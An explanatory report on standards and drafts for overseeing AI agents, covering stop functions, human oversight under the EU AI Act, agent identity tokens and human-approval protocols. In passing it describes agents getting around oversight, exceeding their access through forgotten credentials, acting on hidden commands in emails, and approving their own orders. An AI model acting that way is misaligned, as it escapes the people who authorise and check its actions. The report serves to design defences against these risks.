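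She also needs time. When ISO/IEC proposed the project, its statement of purpose was that a transfer "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The introduction to the published text keeps these limits but qualifies them with "ideally". How much time is reasonable depends on the task. Ten minutes is enough to stop a payment that leaves in tonight's batch, but an instant payment would already have gone through.

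Even if she has enough time, she has to understand the state she is taking over. "Payment 2 of 2: retry" could mean that the first payment failed or that the agent is paying in two instalments. If she guesses wrong, she may stop the only valid payment and let the licence lapse. ISO/IEC TS 8200 counts such effects, along with the time and resources spent, as part of the cost of control. Finally, the control has to work when she uses it. TS 8200 includes a chapter on verifying and validating controllability, so a supplier that follows it would test the stop function before a customer needs it.

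### ISO/IEC 42105: guidance on oversight by people

TS 8200 does not require the controller to be a person. A supervising program that halts the purchasing agent can therefore be a controller, and a company could make its agents fully controllable without involving any person. ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. It applies to all types of organisations and covers AI systems from design to retirement. Judging by their scopes, TS 8200 deals with the controls a system has to offer, and 42105 with how people should use them.

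ISO and IEC had already touched on human oversight in a 2022 technical report on ethical and societal concerns about AI. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a legal study in French, divides oversight into understanding, monitoring and intervention. It finds that the 2022 report concentrates on intervention, with the aim of keeping important decisions open to human review, for instance by having a qualified person authorise automated decisions. Under the report, organisations should also assess critically how and when to delegate decisions to AI. For agents, this question arises before the question of how to stop them. A company can decide, for example, that an agent may compare software licences but not buy them.

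The new guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, has moved slowly. The ballot on the committee draft opened on 20 December 2024, and the twelve-week ballot on the Draft International Standard opened on 24 November 2025. The German public enquiry on the draft closed on 16 February 2026. The Serbian national catalogue lists the opening of the November ballot as the latest stage, and the German one still lists a draft, but national catalogues can lag behind ISO's own. Once published, 42105 will be a full International Standard, but its title describes it as guidance, so an auditor would probably have few requirements to check.

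### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains, the provider (the company that develops the system) must build in some oversight measures, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must put others in place.

Unlike the purchasing agent, an agent that recruits staff falls under this duty. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, classify as high-risk an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts the rejection emails. A recruiter who oversees it must be able to:

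- **Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation.** She might need to know that the agent reads scanned CVs badly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- **Interpret its output correctly.** A score of 70 could be a place among this week's applicants or an estimate of how well someone would do the job.
- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** She can ignore the ranking, put another candidate first or withdraw a rejection.
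- **Intervene in its operation or stop it**, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In this list, "override" applies only to an output, and halting the system is a separate ability. The distinction is clear for software that only ranks candidates, because a recruiter can disregard a bad ranking before anything has happened. When an agent sends the rejection email itself, the output is already an action by the time she sees it, and she can't unsend the email, though she can write to the candidate again.

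*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, matches the abilities in Article 14 to features of the product. For example, the Escape key interrupts the agent, and a rewind command takes it back to an earlier point. But no control on the user's computer can recall a message the agent has sent, a file it has published or code it has pushed to a shared repository. The handbook therefore proposes putting a gate before such actions instead of relying on someone to monitor them. This is the handbook's own interpretation of the Act, but it follows from the limits of reversal that ISO/IEC describes.

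### The European draft standard

Article 14 does not specify how fast a stop must work or how a provider should test for automation bias. CEN and CENELEC are filling in such details in a standard meant to give providers a recognised way to show compliance.

CEN's draft rules on human oversight have moved from prEN 18229-1 to prEN 18229-3, which makes it easy to look up the wrong document. Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, and the Spanish AI supervision agency AESIA (2025) still referred to it under that title in December 2025. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, and its title now mentions only human oversight. Part 1 is now about logging and entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026.

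DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 7 August 2026, with the enquiry due to close on 7 October. According to Nannini and colleagues, CEN and CENELEC have allowed six of their most delayed AI drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. If Part 3 is one of the six, it could become a European standard without a further vote, but if it isn't, publication by the end of 2026 looks optimistic.

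CEN/CENELEC wrote the draft mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. It contains requirements as well as guidance, which makes it firmer than ISO/IEC 42105. The table of contents starts from risk. A clause on a "reaction timeframe" comes directly after the one on identifying risk scenarios, so a provider probably has to work out how quickly a person must respond before choosing a measure. The draft then groups measures into three categories. In the case of the recruiting agent, they might look like this:

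| Category in the draft | Possible use with a recruiting agent |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Every Friday, a recruiter rereads a sample of the week's rejections |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The agent flags an applicant whose CV it could not read, and a recruiter steps in |
| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter follows the ranking while the agent builds it |

Another clause covers the functions that let a designated person intervene: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. These correspond to the last two abilities in Article 14. DIN also lists clauses on testing for automation bias, training material, and overload and conflict among the people assigned to oversight. One heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the committee has evidently accepted that some systems act faster than any person can. How it wants providers to handle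 such systems will matter a great deal for agents, because an agent can complete a chain of purchases before someone has read the first alert.

None of the headings mentions agents or delegation, but a general clause can still apply to an agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard implementing Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight that autonomous, multi-step systems create. The CEN/CENELEC entry for Part 3 lists one of them, Enrico Panai, as a convenor, so they have inside knowledge of the work. But the drafts were confidential when they wrote, and they based this point on the law and on what CEN and CENELEC had made public.

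### Do these texts fit chains of agents?

The general texts are easiest to apply when one system presents one result to one person, such as a credit assessment that a loan officer accepts or rejects. They are not strictly limited to this case, since ISO/IEC accepts that a system can have many components, each with its own control points, and the European draft provides for several overseers. However, the overseer's abilities in Article 14 all concern "the system" and its output.

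Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars have already found that agents strain the AI Act's assumptions of a distinct technical product, a stable set of risks and fixed roles for the companies involved, because agents delegate, adapt and work through chains of tools. Suppose the recruiting agent asks another firm's agent to check a candidate's references, and that agent passes a Portuguese letter to a third agent for translation. The recruiter sees "not recommended". The cause may be a mistranslated sentence, but she has been trained on the limits of the recruiting agent and does not know about the translation agent. If she stops her own agent, the other two may carry on.

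Agents whose behaviour changes over time pose a separate difficulty. Nannini and colleagues see no problem when an agent picks tools from a documented list, because the provider can test and document that behaviour beforehand. They worry about agents that find new ways to combine tools, build up memories that alter their behaviour, or learn to get around oversight. An overseer cannot know a system's limits if they keep changing. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot satisfy the Act if its provider cannot trace these changes. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the argument will apply once those duties take effect.

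They also hold that Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and that a well-designed stop button does not prove the oversight is effective. The provider would need records for each action: what the agent proposed, which level of oversight applied, whether the notice reached the responsible person, what that person decided and why, and what happened next. This is a strict interpretation, since Article 14 does not specify such records. Keeping them would be burdensome when an agent takes hundreds of small steps an hour.

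ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, has a similar mismatch with self-driving vehicles. It defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm through the driver's timely reactions, and grades hazards from generally controllable to difficult or uncontrollable. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that these grades assume an attentive driver, so they cannot apply directly to vehicles that drive themselves. They propose widening controllability to cover the vehicle's own fallback and how predictable the vehicle is to other road users. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary that has an interest in standards that driverless trucks can meet. An agent could likewise fall back to a safe state, for example by holding any payment that it cannot match to an invoice. That would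 make the agent safer, but it would replace human oversight in those cases.

Supporters of general standards can reply that the "system" may be the whole chain. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a system is an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour the individual parts do not, and a complete system includes the services and personnel it needs to operate. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU lawmakers deliberately left the term "agent" out of the Act so that it would apply to AI systems whatever their internal design. They also summarise guidance from the Spanish data protection authority that an agent's autonomy does not relieve the company that deploys it of responsibility for the personal data it processes. They advise providers to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person.

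This reply works well inside one company. It is weaker when the chain extends to another company, because a controller under TS 8200 must be authorised and needs control points to act on. The purchasing company can require the authorisation and control points in its contract with the payment firm, but it cannot arrange them in advance with an agent that its own agent picks mid-task.

The alternative is to oversee the chain at chosen checkpoints. The Spanish authority suggests choosing them by the "rule of 2", under which an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects individuals. The recruiting agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, handles personal data and rejects people. Having a recruiter approve each rejection puts a checkpoint at the step where an error does the most harm, and the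 translation can run unattended. However, the recruiter may read less carefully after many rejections.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, offer a more general method. They reviewed 24 research papers and official documents and found that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set duties without fixing where in a running agent anyone should check them. For each rule, they ask four questions:

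1. Can someone or something observe the event before or at the moment of the action?
2. Is the rule clear enough to automate?
3. Can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
4. If enforcement is imperfect, can records show afterwards what happened?

A rule that passes the first three tests may suit a checkpoint while the agent runs. A rule that fails any of those but passes the fourth is better suited to a later audit. If a rule depends on context or disputed values, people have to decide. If nobody can observe or reconstruct the event, the company can act only through design and its choice of suppliers.

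The 5,000-euro ceiling passes the first three questions once someone has settled whether it includes tax. "Buy only software that the team really needs" fails the second, so it needs a person's judgement. The internal actions of the payment firm's agent fail the first, so the company has to rely on its contract and the firm's records. Koch and Wellbrock ran no experiments, so it is not known whether two companies would sort the same rules the same way. Their test does correct the common mistake of assuming that every important rule needs a live check.

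Checkpoints also have weaknesses. They have to sit outside the model, because a model that refuses a harmful request in text may still carry it out through a tool, according to earlier research reported by Koch and Wellbrock. They also have to take account of what the agent has already done, because a check that looks at one payment at a time will miss the double payment. Some of the research that Koch and Wellbrock reviewed therefore bases the decision on the agent's previous steps as well as its next one. With such a check, the purchasing company could catch a duplicate request from its own agent, but not a duplicate made by the payment firm's agent, which it would find out about from its bank statement.

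## Identifying an agent and limiting what it may do

A checkpoint has to identify who or what made each request. Suppose the manager gives the purchasing agent her own password for the procurement system, the software the company uses to place orders. Every order the agent places is then recorded under her name, so when the finance department looks at the record on Friday, it will appear that she bought the licence herself. She also cannot block the agent without locking herself out, and if a second agent uses the same password, she cannot stop one and leave the other running.

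According to Fisher, the lack of accountability with such shared logins matters most in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction they made. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account causes the same problem even if nobody shares a password, because it can do whatever she can. Developers also give agents API keys, fixed strings that let a program access a service. A key works for anyone who has it, so it does not prove who is using it, and people often leave keys in configuration files and logs.

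The remedy combines authentication, which establishes who is asking, with authorisation, which decides what they may do. Permissions and orders to stop must both apply to an identified agent. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security argued at an online IETF meeting in June that engineers have to solve identity before they can reason about authorisation.

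### A draft built from existing standards

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal at the IETF for identifying agents and limiting what they may do. This Internet-Draft (draft-klrc-aiagent-auth) describes how to combine standards that companies already use, and it proposes no new protocol. The six engineers who wrote it work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these firms sell identity services, so they gain if agents run on what their customers already have.

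Kasselman and colleagues posted the first version on 2 March 2026 as an individual submission. By September, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the original draft's record. The text is now the group's work but is still not a standard.

The draft treats an agent as a "workload", a running piece of software that must identify itself to other software. It uses WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) for identity and OAuth 2.0 for delegation.

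### One purchase, step by step

Under the July version of the draft, the licence renewal could run as follows:

1. The company gives the purchasing agent exactly one identifier, such as the company's domain name followed by "purchasing-agent". It stays the same for as long as the agent's identity exists, so records from March and October refer to the same agent.
2. The company's platform issues a credential that ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. It can first check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, and the platform renews it automatically.
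3. The agent sends the manager to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues permissions. She logs in, preferably with a passkey, reads what access the agent wants and approves it. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and proves its own identity with the credential from step 2. The server has now checked the manager and the agent separately, and the agent has never seen her password.
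5. The agent presents the token to the procurement system with its order. The system either verifies the token itself or asks the authorisation server whether it is still valid. It then compares the order with the token's limits and with its own rules.
6. To pay, the agent has to call the payment firm's agent, which a different authorisation server protects. The purchasing agent exchanges its token at the company's server for a signed grant. It presents the grant to the payment firm's server, which issues a second, narrower token.
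7. Inside the payment firm, the receiving agent exchanges the second token for a "transaction token" that covers only this payment. If someone changes the amount from 4,800 to 48,000 euros, the token no longer authorises the payment.

An access token usually works for more than one transaction, so an attacker who finds one in a log file could use it to start a new payment. To prevent this, the payment firm's internal services pass each other the transaction token instead of the access token.

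The table shows what the two access tokens might contain. The draft names the first four fields. The standard format for these tokens adds the issuer and the expiry time. The last field comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension.

| Field | Question it answers | Token for the procurement system | Token for the payment firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| client_id | Which software is acting? | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
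| sub | For whom? | The manager | The manager |
| aud | Who may accept the token? | The procurement system | The payment firm's agent |
| scope | What kind of action? | Compare offers, order renewals | Make a payment |
| iss | Who issued it? | The company's server | The payment firm's server |
| exp | Until when? | The end of the day | Ten minutes from now |
| authorization_details | Within what precise limits? | Design program, at most 5,000 euros | 4,800 euros to this vendor |

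If the manager shares her password with her agent, the procurement system cannot distinguish between the first two rows. When both fields are filled in, the system can refuse the agent and still serve the manager, or apply stricter rules to the agent than to her.

The last row matters most for the spending limit. A scope is often just a label such as "payments", with no room for an amount. Fisher explains that dissatisfaction with such coarse, fixed scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests. AuthZEN allows the limit to be kept in a separate policy system instead.

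The manager's instruction usually arrives in ordinary language and has to be translated into these fields. Kasselman and colleagues call the instruction a "mission" and expect a planning step to work out which access it requires, but they leave the method out of scope. If the manager asks for "the usual design software" and the planning step picks the wrong product, every later check will enforce the wrong limits, even if it works as designed.

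A stolen token is a separate risk, because many tokens work for whoever presents them. The draft therefore lets the agent sign each request with the key from step 2, so a thief would need the key as well. The July version also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. Kasselman and colleagues had not included this ban in the June version's rules for issuing credentials. The software around the model has to attach the credentials after the model chooses an action. A command hidden in a supplier's email then cannot make the model reveal a token, but it could still make the model request a payment that the token allows.

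### How much of this already exists

The claim to reuse existing standards is only partly right. Steps 3 to 5 use published specifications, since the core of OAuth dates from 2012 and the standard for exchanging tokens from 2020. But the specifications for transaction tokens and for carrying authority from one company's server to another's were still drafts in June 2026. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* shows that WIMSE's own architecture, identifier and credential documents were also drafts then. A company doesn't have to wait for the WIMSE identifiers and credentials, because SPIFFE, an identity system that many companies already run, does much of the same job. IETF's published notes from the working group's July meeting list the credentials document among those approaching the group's last call for comments.

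Participants in the June meeting mostly wanted the group to take up the agent draft, but they had reservations about its content. Yaron Sheffer thought it read more like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear whether WIMSE was enough on its own or needed OAuth for critical parts. Two developers might therefore both follow the draft, use only approved parts, and still build systems that cannot communicate with each other. Another participant wanted the work to cover chains of several agents. Justin Richer, one of the chairs, asked what it looks like when an agent resembles a workload, since the draft should fit those cases well and avoid others.

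A purchasing agent on the company's own servers easily fits the description, but an agent running on an employee's laptop under her account does not, because the computer may have no separate identity to give it. Fisher recommends confining local agents, for example in a sealed-off part of the computer, but notes that specialists have not yet agreed on a standard way to deploy agents.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft by an Anthropic employee, adapts the framework to platforms that run thousands of agents. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns to another agent, and signs a statement on the agent's behalf. A service has to establish trust in the platform only once, and can then tell the agents apart. This is convenient if the purchasing company rents its agent, but every service then depends on the platform to identify the right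 agent.

### NIST's concept paper and the comments on it

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence also prefers existing standards. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is mostly a project plan with questions and gives companies no instructions. NIST (2026) set a 2 April deadline for comments. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper starts by treating agents as identifiable entities, whereas many companies now run automation under shared credentials.

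Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) discusses whether an agent's identity should be fixed or specific to a task. If the purchasing agent received a new identity for each renewal, a stolen credential would be useless once the renewal was complete, but the finance department would have to match hundreds of identities to one agent. Under the IETF draft's compromise, the identifier is stable but the credentials and tokens expire quickly. This seems the better choice for most companies, although a stable identifier makes it easier for outside firms to track one agent's activities over time.

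The paper also discusses what information should accompany an agent's identity. The payment firm needs to know that someone at the company authorised the payment, but perhaps not that person's name or department. Kasselman and colleagues want tokens to disclose only what the receiving service needs, and they forbid exposing the user's identity to unrelated services. A company could give the payment firm a pseudonym for the manager and keep the record of who it refers to. If the payment went wrong, the payment firm would then have to ask the company who she was.

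Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for systems that let organisations reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it, including when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. They also wanted a clear separation between what a person intended and what the agent executed. An access token records the person's intention only to the extent that someone has translated it into the token's fields.

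NIST has since released a summary of the comments on an online hub. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, further material will appear there for feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed comment period. The page still calls the project "potential" and leaves open whether it will include a demonstration. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) announced a talk for 10 November on the feedback and NIST's next steps.

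Fisher's post, which draws on the comments, distinguishes agents used inside a company from those used by its customers, a difference that the concept paper's focus on companies might obscure. Inside a company, the IT department can require every agent to have its own identity. A shop that sells to the public has little control over its customers' agents, and it may be unable to tell an agent from a customer who has shared her login with it. Fisher reports broad agreement that the secure method must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

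A demonstration would still be useful. The IETF draft combines parts from several working groups and the OpenID Foundation, but it does not show whether one vendor's authorisation server will accept a grant from another's. NIST's laboratory could test this by running the licence renewal through commercial products.

### The ITU's work on identity and invocation

Six of the ITU's 25 work items on agents cover much of this topic. The table gives their planned content as ITU-T Study Group 17 described it in June. The group was already developing X.dpidm-aAI before its June plenary, where it added the other five.

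| Work item | Planned content | Nearest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| X.dpidm-aAI | Terms and design guidelines for managing agents' identities | The IETF draft's model of identity management |
| X.aiidm | A common data model for an agent's identity, including links to its controller, model and governance policies | Optional attributes in WIMSE credentials |
| XSTR.athena | "Telco-grade" identification, delegation, life cycle and accountability | WIMSE and OAuth |
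| XSTR.id-AA-dis | Authentication and authorisation with decentralised identity | OAuth for limited, task-specific access |
| X.AIA-dii-req | Security requirements for agents with different decentralised identity systems | OAuth drafts on crossing from one company to another |
| X.S-AIAI | Threats, security requirements and a standard workflow when an agent calls tools or other agents | OAuth, MCP and A2A |

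X.aiidm could add the most. A WIMSE identifier names a piece of software within one organisation's systems, but not the language model the software uses or who answers for it. If the company replaced the purchasing agent's model with a cheaper one, the identifier could stay the same. The IETF draft lets credentials carry further attributes, so the company could record the change, but a payment firm would have to know where to look and what the entry meant. A shared vocabulary would help if the people who build credentials adopt it.

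The items on decentralised identity cover agents from firms that have no contract with each other. Step 6 only works if the payment firm's server accepts grants from the company's server, which the two firms can arrange in a contract. But the purchasing agent may also find a translation agent in the middle of a task, when no such contract exists with the translation firm. Under a decentralised scheme, the purchasing agent carries a signed credential, and the translation firm can check the signature with keys from a shared registry, so the firms don't need a shared login provider. X.AIA-dii-req assumes a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations keep jointly, for this purpose. The signature shows that a particular company vouches for the agent, but the firms still need an agreement on whom to trust, and the translation firm has to decide whether that includes this company.

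XSTR.athena overlaps most with the IETF's work, but its premise contradicts that of Kasselman and colleagues. Study Group 17 argues that existing mechanisms were made for human users, devices or applications and are insufficient for autonomous agents. Kasselman told the June meeting that AI is software, so engineers are not starting from scratch, and he warned against inventing new "AI" protocols. His argument is stronger for the licence renewal, because each step has a known mechanism and the missing pieces are extensions of OAuth and WIMSE. The ITU's premise is more plausible for agents that act for long periods across many networks without a single operator. As XSTR.athena is only a technical report, it could usefully list what telecommunications companies need that WIMSE lacks. If it specifies a separate identity system instead, developers will have to support both systems or ignore one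 of them.

X.S-AIAI is harder to judge from its outline. A systematic list of threats at each stage of a call would be useful, including threats from reusable software modules that an agent picks up as it works. But developers already follow the workflow in MCP, and they would have little reason to adopt the one planned for X.S-AIAI unless it was compatible with MCP's or a regulator required it.

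The ITU's Study Group 17 has proposed a common identity stack to the IETF, with X.dpidm-aAI as the first candidate. The proposal would make the most sense if the ITU contributed the vocabulary and the analysis of cross-border trust, and used the IETF's tokens.

### What happens to authority over several hops

Each token in a chain should allow no more than the one before it, a restriction engineers call attenuation. Attenuation depends on every server along the way.

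The simplest failure occurs when the procurement system forwards the agent's original token to another service, which can then do everything the agent could. Kasselman and colleagues call this an "anti-pattern", a common solution that developers should avoid. A less obvious failure occurs when a limit crosses a boundary between companies. The company's server has the limit "at most 5,000 euros for the design program", but the payment firm's server may only have a scope called "payments". The new token is then broader than the old one, although each server has followed its own rules. The draft recommends but does not require narrower tokens when services pass authority on, and it has no procedure for the company to check what the payment firm's server has issued.

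The record of who acted can also omit an agent. Suppose the payment firm's agent now calls a bank. The token for the bank names the payment agent as the software and the manager as the person, but it no longer names the purchasing agent. OAuth's token exchange has an optional field that identifies the acting party and can also list those that acted before it. The draft relies on token exchange but sets no rule for when to fill in that field. The manager might learn from the bank that a payment firm acted in her name, but not which of her company's agents had asked it to.

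Small permissions can also add up to a large one. In the double payment, each request could receive its own valid transaction token, because these tokens prevent changes to the amount but not repeat payments. Different kinds of permissions can also combine, as when an agent may both read suppliers' emails and pay suppliers. The ITU's planned requirements for AI service interfaces include "combination control", which may address this, though the outline does not explain the term.

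### What a valid token leaves open

Even with one agent and one service, a token only sets the outer limit of what the agent may do. The purchasing agent can still renew a program that nobody in the company uses any more, or accept a price of 4,800 euros when the vendor would have settled for 3,500. Both purchases pass every check, and so does a purchase prompted by a hidden command in an email, as long as it stays within the limits. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments or change contracts, with actions that look legitimate in the audit log.

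Narrow permissions reduce the damage in such cases, but they restrict an agent only at services that check them. Fisher warns that an agent pursuing its goal may gain wider access by exploiting a weakness or using a forgotten credential it finds. An old API key in a shared folder could let the purchasing agent order software without showing its token. The company therefore has to revoke old credentials it no longer needs as well as issue good new ones.

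Short expiry times help when someone notices a mistake late, and they reduce the need for explicit revocation when a manager wants to stop an agent mid-task. But an agent can still make a bad payment with a token that lasts ten minutes. In step 3, the manager approved a class of purchases before the agent had found an offer. If she wants to decide on the specific vendor and price, the agent has to ask her again.

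## Human approval before an agent acts

If the purchasing agent asks the manager in a chat window to approve the renewal, she depends on the agent's description of the purchase. If the agent has misread 4,800 euros as 480, it will ask her to approve 480, and the order may still go out at the vendor's price. Protocols for human approval try to avoid this by having another system hold the order, show her the details it has received, ask for her approval and keep evidence of her answer.

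Two Internet-Drafts describe such protocols in enough detail to follow each message. One has expired, and neither is a standard.

### CHEQ: the service asks the person

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) starts from two examples of agent mistakes. In the first, a user debates with an AI travel agent whether to fly business class or coach, then tells it to go ahead. The agent misunderstands and books a business-class seat the user cannot afford. In the second, a user gives a banking agent his account details, but the language model gets the account number wrong and the money goes to a stranger. The user has also disclosed his account number to the language model.

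The three engineers, who work for Five9, Bitwave and Cisco, wanted a confirmation step that does not depend on the model at all. They split the agent into the model, which chooses actions, and an "executor", the ordinary software that sends them. They also add a confirmation server, which shows the person what is about to happen. For the licence renewal, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The manager tells the agent to renew the licence. The model chooses the action and its details, and the executor sends the order to the procurement system.
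2. The procurement system recognises that an agent is calling, for example from the client identifier in the access token. Its policy requires a person to confirm such orders, so it holds the order and replies "202 Accepted", the standard web code for a request that a server has received but not completed. The reply contains three web addresses: one for the confirmation server, one for this particular order and one for the eventual result.
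3. The executor keeps the result address and passes the addresses on to the manager's browser.
4. The browser opens the confirmation server and gives it the address of the order. The manager logs in.
5. The confirmation server fetches the details from the procurement system. They arrive as a "CHEQ object", which the procurement system has signed so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
6. The confirmation server displays the details, and the manager accepts or rejects the order.
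7. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the object to the procurement system. If she rejects, it returns only the rejection.
8. The executor, which has been checking the result address, picks up the outcome and passes it to the model.

The screen in step 6 shows the operation, each value in the order and a description in the manager's language. In the draft's example, a traveller sees the flight number, a note identifying it as the overnight flight from Newark to Madrid, the date and the price of 1,200 dollars. These are the values the service will use, so a model that has misread the price cannot change the figure on the screen. The manager can catch a wrong product, price or account if she reads the screen.

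Rosenberg and colleagues go too far when they conclude that CHEQ eliminates any risk of the model inventing an action that the user does not want. The procurement system still has to request the manager's confirmation, and she has to notice the mistake. The system won't request confirmation if the agent uses her password, since the order then appears to come from her. CHEQ also does not check that whoever confirms is human, so an agent with her login could approve its own order.

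The addresses in step 3 also pass through the agent. A compromised agent could not change the signed details, but it could send the manager to a fake confirmation page that collects her password. The draft has no section on security threats, and Rosenberg and colleagues had not settled the signature format as of the last revision.

### Keeping private data away from the agent

Because the confirmation happens outside the model, CHEQ can also collect information that the user does not want the agent to have. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer. The bank offers agents a "transfer funds" function that takes no account numbers or amount. When the agent calls it, the bank holds the request and returns the addresses. The user then enters both account numbers and the amount on the bank's own page, and the agent learns only that the transfer went through.

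The model cannot get an account number wrong if it never handles one. But the bank acts as its own confirmation server here and never creates a CHEQ object, so there is no signed record that another company could check.

CHEQ could also work across a chain of agents. If the payment firm's agent wanted the manager to confirm the 4,800 euros, it could pass the addresses back through Agent2Agent to the purchasing agent, which would pass them to her. But CHEQ assumes that the user is already known to both the service and the confirmation server. The manager may have no account with the payment firm, and she has none with a translation service her agent found ten minutes ago. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation could run one confirmation server for many services, and they admit that this requirement may be controversial.

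### What became of CHEQ

The IETF lists the draft by Rosenberg and colleagues as expired and archived on 22 April 2026. It was an individual submission that no working group had adopted, and the IETF's record shows no successor.

The draft most similar to CHEQ may be a proposal posted to the IETF for "transaction challenges" in OAuth. Under this proposal, a service that requires human confirmation sends the agent a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to the authorisation server, which obtains the approval and issues a token for that transaction. The company would not need a separate confirmation server, because the system that already issues its permissions would request the approval. A July IETF draft called counter-sign also covers human approval of high-stakes actions, and describes the approval step in current deployments as improvised. Neither draft formally replaces CHEQ.

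### Authorization receipts: the person signs one exact action

Under CHEQ, the manager clicks a button and the confirmation server signs the approval. A hacked server, or one run by a dishonest operator, could therefore sign an approval she never gave. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) has the approver's own device sign instead.

Iman Schrock, who wrote the draft, works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., which stands to gain if others adopt the draft's protocol of the same name. The draft is listed as an active individual submission with no working group behind it. It is changing quickly and reached its twelfth revision on 16 August, six revisions after the one from early July. Its "Standards Track" label reflects the status Schrock is seeking for it.

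The protocol relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The company's approval service writes the proposed order in a fixed format and computes its hash. If anyone changes 4,800 euros to 4,801, the hash no longer matches. The service then builds a record for the manager to sign, which for the renewal might contain:

| Field | Content for the renewal | What it is for |
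|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Fingerprint of the order: this program, this vendor, 4,800 euros | Ties the approval to one exact order |
| Policy and its hash | The company's purchasing rule, version 12 | Fixes which version of the rule applied |
| Initiator | The purchasing agent | Shows that the agent did not approve its own order |
| Audience | The procurement system | Stops other systems from accepting the approval |
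| Approver | The manager's identifier | Links the signature to a registered key |
| One-time number (nonce) | At least 128 random bits | Distinguishes this approval from every other |
| Attempt number | Random, and the same for all approvers of this order | Prevents anyone from combining approvals from different attempts |
| Validity window | 14:00 to 14:15 | Limits how long the approval lasts |

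The manager's phone or laptop displays the order, and she approves it with a fingerprint or PIN. Her device signs the hash of the whole record with a key that the approval service does not have. The signing uses WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. If she refuses, the device signs the refusal too, so nobody can later turn it into an approval.

Before placing the order, the procurement system recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, the time, the audience and its own current policy. The result is "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". For example, if the policy requires checking the list of revoked keys and the system cannot reach that list, the result is indeterminate and must not count as a pass. A satisfied result shows only that the evidence is in order, and the authorisation server still decides whether to permit the purchase. The procurement system then marks the approval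 as used, so it can reject a second order that relies on the same approval.

This is the strongest of three arrangements that Schrock distinguishes. In a weaker one, a program between the agent and the procurement system does the checking. This guards against the agent's mistakes, but whoever controls the program's code can bypass the check. In the weakest, the agent acts regardless, and the receipts only help with a later audit. Suppliers have to declare which arrangement they use, which is sensible because all three could produce the same receipt.

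### Checking a receipt offline

After the purchase, the approval service assembles a receipt and enters it in a log. An auditor can check the receipt later without contacting the company or the approval service. She needs the receipt, the log's public key, and a trusted copy of the approvers' keys or of the signed value that identifies the company's key directory. In the simpler July revision, Schrock describes six steps:

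1. She recomputes the hash of the order and compares it with the hash in the receipt.
2. She recomputes the hash of each signed record and confirms that it refers to this order, this policy version and a different approver each time.
3. She verifies each signature against the approver's key and checks that the key was valid when the service issued the request.
4. She confirms that the agent appears nowhere among the approvers and that there are enough of them.
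5. She checks that the log contains the receipt. The log operator combines the hashes of all entries into a single value and signs it, and a short list of hashes inside the receipt connects it to that value.
6. She confirms that the signing and the final commitment both fell within the validity window.

In July, Schrock wrote that an offline check could confirm an approval "exactly once". The latest revision, from August, withdraws this claim and says only that systems sharing one record of used approvals will accept each approval at most once. The duplicate payment could therefore still happen if the procurement system and the payment firm kept separate records. Each could accept the same approval, and neither receipt would show that the other existed.

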